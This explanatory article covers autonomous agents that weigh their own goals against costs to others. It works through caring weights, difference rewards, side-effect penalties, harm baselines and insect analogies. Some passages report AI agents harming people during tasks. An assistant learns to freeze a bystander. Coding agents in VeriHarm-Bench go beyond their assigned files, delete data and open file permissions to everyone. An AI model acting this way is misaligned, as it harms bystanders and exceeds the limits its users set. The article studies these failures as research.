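# Autonomous agents that weigh their own goals against costs to others

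## What is a socially aware agent?

A socially aware agent is a program, robot or vehicle that chooses its own actions and considers the burdens they place on other people as well as on itself. Roboticists, traffic engineers, game theorists and machine-learning researchers study such agents under various names, such as "altruistic", "considerate" and "socially responsible". The idea has been around in agent research for about thirty years.

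A delivery robot on a narrow pavement meets a wheelchair user coming the other way, with two people walking behind her and no room to pass. If the robot keeps going, it saves a minute, but she has to reverse to the last dropped kerb. If it pulls into a driveway and waits, she is barely inconvenienced. A robot programmed to consider only delivery time will keep going every time, even when it is working correctly.

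Real cases resemble this one. Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), part of a British walking charity's campaign against the robots, describes the same blockage. The robots stay on the pavement, so on a narrow stretch a robot and a pedestrian cannot get past each other. The charity considers this most dangerous for a wheelchair user with no dropped kerb nearby, or for a blind person whose guide dog will not step into the road. In a MyJoyOnline story, Chicago resident John Roberts says his family had to dodge a robot on "the one strip reserved for walking". ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco robots in the same city rerouted at once on leaving their station and filled the sidewalk.

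### The basic terms

The robot's *task objective* is the quantity that its designers set it to minimise or maximise, here the delivery time. The firm that runs the robot is its *principal*, the party on whose behalf it acts, and the wheelchair user is a *third party*. The *cost to others* is whatever an action adds to the costs of everyone except the agent, which economists call an externality. The *social cost* is the total borne by everyone affected, including the agent. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines it as the plain sum of all the players' costs. Designers sometimes weight the sum. *Relationship Design for Socially-Aware Behavior in Static Games* (Chen, Bayiz and colleagues, 2022) adds up the delays of all the cars on a two-lane road, then studies a second version in which an ambulance's delay counts for more.

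Robotics papers often use "social cost" more narrowly, to mean a penalty for making people uncomfortable. *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments* (2025) is typical in giving every point on the floor a social cost that rises with proximity to a person. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2025), in *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*, assign a social cost to cutting a queue or driving between two people in conversation. This penalty excludes the robot's own travel, so it is closer to the cost to others. It is still a stand-in for that cost, because the designer picks the size of the penalty and nobody has measured what the person in the queue lost.

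### The caring weight

Most designs share one general form. The agent picks the action with the lowest value of

own cost + *w* × cost to others

where *w* is the *caring weight*. At *w* = 0 the agent is selfish. At *w* = 1 a minute of a stranger's time counts as much as a minute of its own, and the agent minimises social cost. A negative weight describes spite. (Psychologists measure the same trade-off in people as an angle, the social value orientation.)

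Papers write this formula in different ways, so their values of α are not directly comparable. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each agent (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the social cost. If the social cost is the sum of all agents' costs, the agent's own cost appears in both terms with weights that add up to 1. The formula then equals the agent's own cost plus α times the cost to others, so α is the caring weight. Apt and Schäfer instead add α times the social cost to the agent's own cost. This gives the agent's own cost a weight of 1 + α and others' costs a weight of α, so the caring weight is α/(1 + α). For example, an α of 3 gives a caring weight of 0.75, and the caring weight stays below 1 for any finite α.

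"Altruistic" also has more than one meaning. In traffic research it usually describes an agent that minimises social cost. The 2011 formula goes no further than this, because α is at most 1. Elsewhere the word can mean an agent that gives its own cost no weight.

Suppose the robot on the pavement can push through, pull in and wait, or go round the block. The table gives invented delays in seconds, then the weighted total for four values of *w*, with the robot's choice in bold.

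| Option | Robot's delay | Others' delay | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 60 | 150 | **60** | **97.5** | 210 | 810 |
| Pull in and wait | 120 | 30 | 120 | 127.5 | **150** | 270 |
| Go round the block | 240 | 0 | 240 | 240 | 240 | **240** |

Pushing through saves the robot 60 seconds compared with waiting but delays the others by 120 seconds more, so the robot stops choosing it once *w* passes 60/120, or 0.5. Going round the block takes the robot 120 seconds longer than waiting and saves the others 30, so the robot does this only when *w* passes 4. Between 0.5 and 4, it waits. A robot with a weight of 0.25 has some concern for others, but here it behaves exactly like a selfish one.

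In the last column, where *w* = 5, the robot takes the option with the highest social cost of the three, 240 seconds compared with 210 for barging through. When a single agent chooses alone and knows the costs, a weight of 1 always gives the lowest social cost, and a higher weight can give a higher one than selfishness would.

A co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics told Fortune (2025) that people have rights to the sidewalk and robots do not. The article describes a "socially aware" engineering approach that puts human comfort ahead of robotic efficiency. A delivery firm presumably means something weaker than this, because taken literally it sets no limit on the caring weight, and any saving to a pedestrian, however small, would justify any detour.

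*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case with a separate weight, or "caring coefficient", for each person. An AI agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and they lose one point for each step. Alice also loses 20 points whenever someone walks on her flowers. The agent gives itself and Bob a weight of 1 throughout. When it ignores Alice, it takes the short way through her garden. When it gives her a weight of 1, it walks round. When it gives her a weight of 10, it builds a fence to keep Bob off the flowers as well. The fence takes 50 points to build, which is more than the 20 Alice would lose if Bob walked on her flowers, but less than the 200 that loss counts for at a weight of 10. Bob then has to take the longer path, so he bears part of the burden of the agent's extra concern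 for Alice.

### Prediction and teamwork are different things

Much of the research on robots among people concerns prediction, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. A robot can predict this very well without having any concern for the pedestrian. In *Bi3* (2026), a paper on robots navigating around people, one component of the controller forecasts how people will move. A separate cost function adds up penalties for distance from the goal, intruding on someone's personal space and leaving the permitted area, each with its own weight. If a designer set the personal-space weight to zero, the forecasts would be just as accurate, but nothing in the objective would make the robot keep its distance. If the model predicted that a walker would step aside, the robot could even head straight at her because that would be the fastest route.

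Concern for others can also require information that motion forecasts leave out. Eirale and colleagues note that the prediction work they survey covers only people's movement, while some manners don't depend on how people move. For example, it is rude to walk between two people who are talking, even if both are standing still.

Teams that share one goal are also a separate case. Their designer divides a single problem among the agents. David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, call the agents in such a system benevolent, because their prescribed goals serve the whole system. A socially aware agent has its own task, which can conflict with what others need. Ten delivery robots that jointly minimise the fleet's total delivery time will give way to each other, but all ten may still push past the wheelchair user, because that total doesn't include her delay.

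### Rewards, equilibria and dilemmas

Many of these agents learn their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the caring weight *w* stays the same, and the agent tries to increase its own reward plus *w* times the others' reward.

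Eirale and colleagues trained a simulated robot to join a queue in this way, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for cutting in. Pursuing both leads the robot to wait at the end of the line. An agent that pursued only the social part would be useless for the task because, as they point out, it would stay away from people, which is the surest way never to cut a queue.

When several agents choose at once, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a state in which no agent can do better by its own standard by changing only its own choice. Suppose two robots from rival firms arrive at opposite ends of the narrow stretch. If both hold back and take turns, each loses 2 minutes. If only one pushes in, it loses 1 minute and the robot that gives way loses 4. If both push in, they jam and lose 3 minutes each. Whatever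 the other robot does, a robot loses less time by pushing in (1 minute instead of 2, or 3 instead of 4), so two selfish robots end up in the jam, which is the only equilibrium.

The *price of anarchy* measures this waste as the social cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, which here is 6 minutes over 4, or 1.5. If both robots had a caring weight of 1, each would compare total costs instead (4 against 5, or 5 against 6), both would hold back, and the ratio would fall to 1. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues compute the ratio from the agents' actual costs even when the agents are minimising something else, so concern for others lowers it only if it changes what the robots do.

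The two robots are in a *social dilemma*, where each gains by acting selfishly but both lose if both do so. Apt and Schäfer analyse the version with many players, called the public goods game. Suppose four players have ten coins each, and a central authority doubles whatever they put into a common pot and shares it equally among them. Each coin a player puts in returns only half a coin to that player, so a selfish player keeps everything. If all four do that, they finish with ten coins each, instead of the twenty each they would have had if they had all put everything in.

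### Where the idea came from

In the 1990s most designers of software agents considered an agent rational if it maximised its own utility, a number for how good the agent judges an outcome to be. Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, called this tradition "solipsistic" and asked for a balance between the needs of the individual and those of the system. Jennings and Campos (1997), in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, described agents that keep their autonomy but draw resources from a wider community and supply resources to it. Their principle of social rationality is close to a caring weight of 1. As David and colleagues quote it, the principle lets an agent take an action "whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss", counting the agent and the society together.

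Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, tested a principle of this kind on simulated agents unloading lorries at a warehouse. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, used the explicit weighted sum, with one weight for the agent's own utility and another for everyone else's, and tested it on simulated firefighting. They also wanted to avoid the opposite fault. Earlier designers who cared about the system had usually considered only the system as a whole, so the individual agent lost its autonomy.

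The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) that all cooperation rests on what goes on in individual minds. In a panel discussion, *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), he added that rationality is an "empty shell". It governs how an agent chooses given its motives, but not what those motives should be, so an altruist can be perfectly rational. He saw two ways to make an agent serve a group: outside incentives, such as a tax on pollution, or pro-social motives built into the agent. Human societies use both, and he wanted experiments to find out which works better in which situations.

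The economist Ken Binmore, on the same panel, argued that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints" and has to accept that they respond to incentives. This objection is weaker for a robot, because its designer can set the weight it gives to others' costs. But the firm that employs the designer also responds to incentives, and a higher weight may mean slower deliveries.

David and colleagues thought utility was the wrong thing to add up, because it takes a lot of computation and leaves out what agents are after, as when a company buys a newspaper at a loss for the prestige. They preferred rules about goals, which they argued are easier to state and perceive than utilities. For instance, an agent may adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its own actions would achieve that goal. The weighted sum is still in use, however, and it requires a figure for what another agent has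 lost.

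## How can an agent measure the cost it imposes on others?

If an agent knows everyone's costs, it can calculate the cost it imposes on others by subtracting their total cost without it from their total cost with it present.

For example, three cars share two lanes. In lane *a*, each car's delay in minutes equals the number of cars in that lane. In lane *b*, which is slower, each car's delay is twice the number of cars in that lane. Two cars are in *a* and one is in *b*, so each car loses 2 minutes.

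| Car removed | Others' delay with it | Others' delay without it | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two in *a* | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| The one in *b* | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 |

All three drivers lose the same amount of time, but a car in *a* delays the others by a minute, while the car in *b* doesn't delay them because it has its lane to itself.

The figure depends on where everyone else is, so an agent has to recalculate it for each option. If the car in *b* moved to *a*, it would be delayed 3 minutes and would delay the two cars there by a minute each. With a caring weight of 1, it counts this as 5 minutes, compared with 2 if it stays, so it stays. A car that moved from *a* to *b* would be delayed 4 minutes and would delay the other car there by 2, compared with 2 minutes for itself and 1 for the other car in *a* if it stayed. The total delay is already at its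 minimum of 6 minutes. Selfish cars would also stay, so concern for others changes nothing here.

People who train groups of agents often use this subtraction as a reward, called the *difference reward*. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes an early form called "wonderful life utility", which is the whole system's utility minus its utility with the agent's part set to zero. Removing a car from *a* cuts the total delay from 6 to 3, and removing the car from *b* cuts it from 6 to 4. The penalty is therefore 3 for a car in *a* and 2 for the car in *b*. Each penalty equals the car's own delay plus its cost to the others, which is the weighted sum at *w* = 1.

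A designer could get the same incentives by giving every agent the system's total as its reward, but agents learn badly from that. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that in a simulation with 168 agents, the total changes mostly because of what the other 167 do. The subtraction removes much of that noise and leaves the part the agent can influence.

Economists use the same idea in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their presence causes everyone else, so that nobody gains by lying about their own costs. The difference reward removes the agent and keeps everyone else's choices fixed, but the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment is calculated as if a planner could rearrange the others. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* calls the difference reward's removal of the agent "purely 'fictional'" because it ignores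 how the system would have reacted. If the car in *b* had never come, the planner would send one of the two cars in *a* to the empty lane, and their total delay would be 3 minutes instead of 4. By this measure, the car in *b* adds 1 minute to the others' total delay, the same as each car in *a*.

### Others' goals are unknown

A delivery robot rarely knows anyone's delay function, or even who will come after it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the known costs with a set of guesses.

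In the basic setting, the agent finishes its task alone before other agents act in the world it leaves behind. A *value function* gives, for each state of the world, the total reward someone can expect to collect from then on. The agent starts with a list of possible value functions and a probability for each. It doesn't need to know how many others there are, because ten value functions could stand for ten people or for ten guesses about one person.

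At every step the agent receives α₁ times its own reward. On the step that ends the task it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, *V*(*s*′) is the worth of that state under one of the guesses, and P(*V*) is the probability of that guess. The sum is the average worth of the final state to whoever comes next. The factor γ discounts later rewards. The two α's are caring coefficients like those in the Alice's garden example. If α₁ is 1 and there is no discounting, α₂ is the caring weight *w*.

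If the penalty comes only at the end and the others' prospects look bad, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this strategy fails when future rewards are not discounted, the agent loses reward at every step, and it has some way to finish for certain. Under these conditions, an agent that might go on forever would face an infinite loss.

The average is only one way of using the guesses. In the table, *s*₀ is the state in which the agent found the world.

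| Variant | What the agent counts at the end |
|---|---|
| Expected | The average of *V*(*s*′) over all the guesses |
| Worst case | The lowest *V*(*s*′) among guesses with any probability at all |
| Avoid harm only | The average of *V*(*s*′) or *V*(*s*₀), whichever is lower |
| Worst-off agent | The lowest expected value of any one agent, after weighting |

The worst-case variant guards against rare disasters, but its result can depend entirely on a guess that has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The avoid-harm-only variant gives no credit for leaving people better off than before, so it removes the reason to do favours. An agent using it can still do damage and then repair just enough of it.

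In one demonstration, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each leaves it somewhere for the next. With α₂ at 10, an agent using the expected variant leaves the doll close to most of the others. An agent using the worst-case variant leaves it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. An agent using the avoid-harm-only variant leaves it where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

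The main experiments use a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory to build a box. In the first experiment, one agent finishes before the other starts. An agent with α₂ = 0 keeps the key, so the next one can't build anything. As α₂ rises, the first agent returns the key, then leaves it nearer the door, and eventually carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory, although it loses an extra 12 points for the wood alone. At that point, it does at least as much work to help as the second agent would have had to do itself.

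In the second experiment both agents act at once, and the second follows a fixed routine. There are only three outcomes:

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key, which produced almost all of the benefit. Letting the second agent use the key first requires a weight above 1, because the first agent loses 8 points to save the second 8, and the total stays the same.

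A variant in the appendix ignores rewards and counts which people can still do which tasks. In one example, an agent borrows the key to a mail room and must leave it in one of three places. Two of five colleagues can get into the nearest place, four into the next, and all five into the farthest. The agent picks the nearest place when α₂ = 1, the middle one when α₂ = 5, and the farthest when α₂ = 25. Here α₂ acts as a limit on how many steps the agent will take so that another colleague can collect a parcel.

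The experimenters gave these agents good guesses, in most cases by training the other agents first and using their value functions. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to work out how to get a realistic distribution. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with the wrong distribution may wrongly calculate that it is protecting people.

### Projecting one's own rewards, or preserving others' choices

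In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) assume that whatever is good or bad for the agent is good or bad for others too. The agent first learns in the usual way how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. At every step, it also constructs an imaginary situation in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses how well it would do there as an estimate of the other's welfare.

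The robot then takes a weighted average of the two figures, with a "selfishness" weight of β on its own and 1 − β on the other's. Dividing the average by β gives the robot's own figure a weight of 1 and the other's a caring weight of (1 − β)/β, which is 1 when β is 0.5 and 3 when β is 0.25.

In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for each step it stays in working order, up to 500. When they collide, the one above or to the right hurts the other. A hurt cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot gains from hurting it. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, though they eventually found ways to survive without hurting the cat. They had learned what a collision did to a robot, but no one had told them that hurting cats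 was bad.

The second test has nine batteries and a human who moves at random. The first battery anyone collects is worth 1 point, the next 0.9, and so on. The split was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot got less than the human.

Projection, in which a robot imagines itself in another agent's place, works to the extent that the other agent resembles the robot. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. Similarly, a pavement robot that has never needed a dropped kerb would learn nothing about kerbs by imagining itself in a wheelchair user's place. The experimenters also built the mechanism for swapping the robot's and cat's places by hand, and it worked even when the robot could not see the cat.

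In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) measure how much another agent can still do, rather than guessing what it wants. Their "altruistic" agent has no task of its own, so it considers only the other agent, the "leader". The simplest of their three measures counts the states the leader can reach within *n* steps. Another uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so that likely states count for more than unlikely ones. The third covers only the leader's next move. A leader equally likely to go in any of four directions has 2 bits of choice, and one that can go in only one direction has none.

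The argument for this is that agents with very different goals mostly do better when they can reach more states. Giving someone more choice is therefore likely to help them when their goal is unknown, though it isn't guaranteed to help with any particular goal.

In one test, a door stayed open only while the altruistic agent stood on a switch, and the leader had to go through the door to reach an apple. Agents that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future stood on the switch. In another test, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor that the leader could enter without help. Some short-sighted agents blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few moves, so by their measure, keeping the leader out protected its choices. Agents that looked further ahead did not block the entrance.

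The measure did well in larger tests. In a foraging game where two agents must approach an apple together, the altruistic agent became about as helpful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three altruistic agents protected the leader better than agents trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect they did better because the leader's choice changes at every step, while its reward changes mostly when a pursuer catches it.

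Counting reachable states can understate the harm to someone who needs one particular thing. A dropped kerb may matter more to a wheelchair user than everything else in the street, but it adds no more to the count than any other place.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure harm using a related quantity, *empowerment*. They study an AI assistant that helps one user while a bystander pursues their own goals nearby. A person's empowerment is how much their actions tell you about the state that will result. It is high if different actions lead to different futures and zero if every action leads to the same one. The harm is the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant minus their empowerment under the trained one. This measure also captures cases that a count of reachable states would miss, where a state is still reachable but the bystander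 can no longer influence whether they reach it.

The experiment used 400 small generated grids with walls and movable boxes, and assistants trained with two different objectives. Neither objective gave the bystander any weight. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal and helps |
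|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, an assistant that inferred the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever they moved near the user, probably because their movements got in the way of that goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it gained little by freezing them. More power did not always make an assistant worse for the bystander, and the choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable.

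Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

### Several agents, one harm

Simple subtraction miscounts harm that several agents cause together. Suppose two warehouse robots carrying large shelves block a corridor and delay a worker by 60 seconds, though either robot alone would leave room to pass. Removing either one would prevent the whole delay, so subtraction attributes 60 seconds to each robot, and the total is twice the actual harm. If there are three robots and any two are enough to block the corridor, removing one changes nothing, so subtraction attributes no delay to any of them.

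*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides a joint penalty among robots so that their shares add up to the whole. A central monitor calculates the penalty for the robots' joint behavior. For each robot, it then calculates how low the penalty could have been if that robot alone had acted differently, such as by carrying a smaller shelf. This calculation keeps the robot present and varies only the features that it controls and that are relevant to the harm. The more a robot could have reduced the penalty, the larger its share.

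Suppose the penalty is 10, the maximum possible. One robot could have reduced it by 8, and the other could not have reduced it at all. For each robot, the formula averages the maximum penalty and the robot's possible reduction, giving 9 and 5 (ignoring a tiny constant). It then scales these to add up to 10, so the shares are about 6.4 and 3.6. The second robot gets the smaller share but is still penalized for a harm it could not have reduced. In the three-robot corridor, the formula splits the penalty equally.

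An older method, the Shapley value, averages each agent's contribution over all the groups it could belong to. The number of groups doubles with every extra agent, so the method is impractical for hundreds of robots.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method, blame assignment, on two small mobile robots in a layout where the robots could not avoid every harmful state. Robots that ignored side effects were in harmful states 40.33% of the time. The figure was 38.86% with the difference reward, 46.83% with a version of the *Be Considerate* reward adapted for several agents acting at once, and 10.33% with blame assignment. The test covered one layout and two robots, but the method also outperformed the alternatives in simulations with many more. It requires the central monitor, which must be given in advance a definition of harm and a measure of its severity.

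### Choosing the baseline

Every measure so far compares what happened with something that didn't. The choice of that something, the *baseline*, can reverse the answer.

The starting state is the easiest baseline, and the avoid-harm-only variant uses it. With this baseline, anything that has since got worse counts as damage, including what people did themselves. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows how this kind of reasoning can make an agent interfere with people. The agent earns a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, so it avoids breaking a vase that someone may later want for flowers. But if a person is eating, future tasks that involve the food are about to become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away.

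Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behavior with a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit only for future tasks that would still have been possible under the default. If a person would have eaten some food anyway, for example, the agent gains nothing by taking it. The researchers prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events.

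The measured cost also depends on when the baseline of doing nothing starts. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the agent compares each step with doing nothing from that moment on, the baseline includes a broken vase once the door is open, so leaving it open counts as harmless. Penalizing the agent for the future damage when it opens the door doesn't help, because the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If the baseline is never having left the house, the vase stays intact in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close the door.

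However, "doing nothing" can be ambiguous. For a car in the middle lane of a motorway, it could mean keeping its speed, braking to a halt or never having set out. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default to others.

Sometimes the right baseline for measuring harm depends on what people owe each other. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she was obliged to give them to him, the baseline is a world where he has them, so she has harmed him. If she had no such duty, the baseline is a world where she keeps them, so the same behavior does him no harm.

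The same question affects Yang and colleagues' figures, because their reference assistant acts at random. In one grid, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user has no use for that corner. This counts as harm because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. It would not count as harm if the reference assistant did nothing. The 27% to 96% range therefore includes some failures to help.

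Backup causes create a different problem, which philosophers call *pre-emption*. If a robot blocks a worker's path, but a rival firm's robot would otherwise have blocked it a second later, the worker is no worse off than without the first robot. Comparing the outcomes with and without that robot therefore puts its cost at zero. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that no simple comparison of this kind can handle pre-emption, and proposes checking instead whether the act caused the outcome and whether the outcome is worse than a default. This gives the intuitive answer that the first robot harmed the worker, but someone still has to choose the default.

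### Adding up different people's costs

The three cars' costs were easy to add because they were all in minutes. Alamdari and colleagues point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. It is also a practical problem, because multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten doesn't change their best choices, so you can't tell from their behavior which scale is right. But it does make their losses count ten times as much in the weighted sum. In the garden example, multiplying Alice's losses by ten has the same effect as raising her caring coefficient from 1 to 10, and the agent builds the fence.

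The other methods have the same problem. Empathic Q-learning values a person's loss at whatever it would be worth to the robot. Measures of choice and empowerment use the same unit, bits, for everyone, but a person with one way out of a room probably cares more about losing it than a person with twenty cares about losing one. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight and admit there is no ground truth about whom to favour. Rustagi and Saisubramanian divided the task reward and the harm penalty by their largest possible values before combining them. That makes the numbers comparable in size, but the worst harm on the designer's list then always counts as 1, whether it is a blocked corridor or a broken leg.

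### Harms nobody modelled

All of these measures rely on a model of the world, and they count any harm missing from the model as zero. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a driverless car that has been carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. If the car's model doesn't include pedestrians getting wet, comparing the world with and without the car won't reveal this harm. Counting the choices people still have wouldn't help much either, since someone in a wet coat can still go almost anywhere.

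Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why designers miss such harms: side effects are hard to foresee, systems end up in places that differ from where they were tested, and people's preferences vary. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a type of problem they say was discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. Harms that stop the agent from doing its job are relatively easy to spot, but a car that splashes a pedestrian can keep driving, so its performance figures wouldn't show the harm.

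Feedback from people can supply some of the missing information, but it is expensive and often late or biased. The agent may also observe a harm without recognising it as one. For example, a robot may detect a scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that anyone minds.

The same thing happens with software agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 cases designed to make AI coding agents cause unintended harm. The agent went beyond the files it was supposed to work on in 58% of cases and deleted or truncated data in 51.3% (the groups overlap). The cases were selected for their harmfulness, so these percentages describe the kinds of harm in the benchmark, not how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. In one case, the instructions asked for "no access issues for teammates", and the agent gave every user of the machine permission to read, change and run the files. It had considered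 the inconvenience to teammates but not the risk of giving everyone else access.

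## How do animals and people weigh their own gain against harm to others?

An agent that has estimated the harm it does must still decide how much weight to give that harm against its own goals. Designers often look to nature for a model, and social insects are a popular choice. A honeybee worker spends her life feeding her mother's young and defending the hive, and she almost never has offspring of her own. Honeybees force much of this reproductive restraint on one another, so the worker is a more complicated model than she seems.

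### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping another animal at a cost to oneself. The condition is

*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings in most animals. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the relatives its carriers help. Relatedness therefore serves as the caring weight.

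Suppose an insect could give up one offspring so that her sister raises three more. Bees, ants and wasps have an unusual system of inheritance, so sisters are related by 0.75 if their mother mated only once. Since 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, which is more than the one offspring she gives up, selection favours helping. But a honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so her workers are related by only 0.3 on average. Since 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is less than one, selection favours keeping the offspring.

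*Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* cites a strong association between monogamy, which makes siblings more closely related, and altruism towards siblings in insects, birds and mammals. Honeybees fit this pattern poorly because they combine low relatedness with extreme self-sacrifice.

Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if nobody stops the workers, and if those that lay eggs do no other work, the share of workers laying eggs in a large colony should settle at (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness between workers. That is 14% when *r* is 0.75 and 54% when it is 0.3. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, the share is at most 0.1%.

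Honeybee workers police each other by killing eggs that other workers have laid, so a worker has little to gain from laying. When a colony loses its queen, the policing stops and about 40% of workers lay. Fewer workers also lay in species where nestmates kill more of the workers' eggs, according to a comparison of the honeybee with nine wasp species.

Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about half of female larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about one in 10,000 does, because adult workers give the rest too little food. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so workers can't stop larvae from becoming queens by limiting their food. Up to 20% of females become queens, and the workers kill the surplus.

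### Do egg-laying workers stop helping?

Honeybee workers can keep helping their colony even when nobody is policing them. In 2013, Nicholas Naeger and colleagues watched colonies after the queen had died, when the workers begin to lay eggs and the colony has no long-term future. According to Macquarie University's *New research provides evolutionary snapshot of surprisingly altruistic bees* (2013), selfish behaviour increased but altruism did not decrease. The bees went on foraging, defending the nest and feeding each other. *Breakdown of division of labor in queenless honey bee colonies*, an earlier conference abstract by Naeger, Even and colleagues (2011), found that queenless workers with developed ovaries were as likely to forage or defend the colony as those without.

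This undercuts an assumption behind the 54% figure, that a worker who lays eggs does no other work. If she keeps working, her laying harms the colony less, and the formula's logic would predict that more than 54% of workers lay eggs. The observed 40% would then be further from the prediction than it first appears.

*Honeybee rebel workers invest less in risky foraging than normal workers* (Kuszewska, Miler and Woyciechowski, 2018) reports contrary evidence from "rebels", workers that grow up without a queen as larvae and develop a greater capacity to lay eggs. The experimenters marked rebels and normal workers from the same four colonies and returned them to their hives. By about 25 days of age, 73% of the rebels were foraging, compared with 87% of the normal workers. Rebels also collected nectar more often than pollen, while normal workers did the opposite. Collecting nectar is safer because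 a bee can use some of her load as fuel on the way home.

The two results may not conflict. The rebels went back to colonies that had a queen, whose offspring would get most of the food. In a queenless colony, the last brood consists of the workers' sons and nephews, so a forager may be feeding her own young along with everyone else's. Her foraging is therefore weaker evidence of altruism than the press account suggests, though it also shows that workers can both lay eggs and help the colony.

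### Right of way on ant trails

Ant traffic has inspired researchers in fields from statistical physics to telecommunications, and its rules are simple enough to copy. Strömbom and Dussutour (2018), in *Self-organized traffic via priority rules in leaf-cutting ants*, simulated a trail 3 metres long and wide enough for only one moving ant. They used rules that earlier experiments had identified in real ants:

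- An ant carrying a leaf has priority over everyone coming the other way.
- An ant leaving the nest stops for an ant with a leaf, but has priority over an ant coming back with nothing.
- An ant coming back with nothing doesn't overtake an ant with a leaf.

The one exception is that when an outbound ant has stopped for a leaf-carrier, some empty ants following close behind the carrier may get through too.

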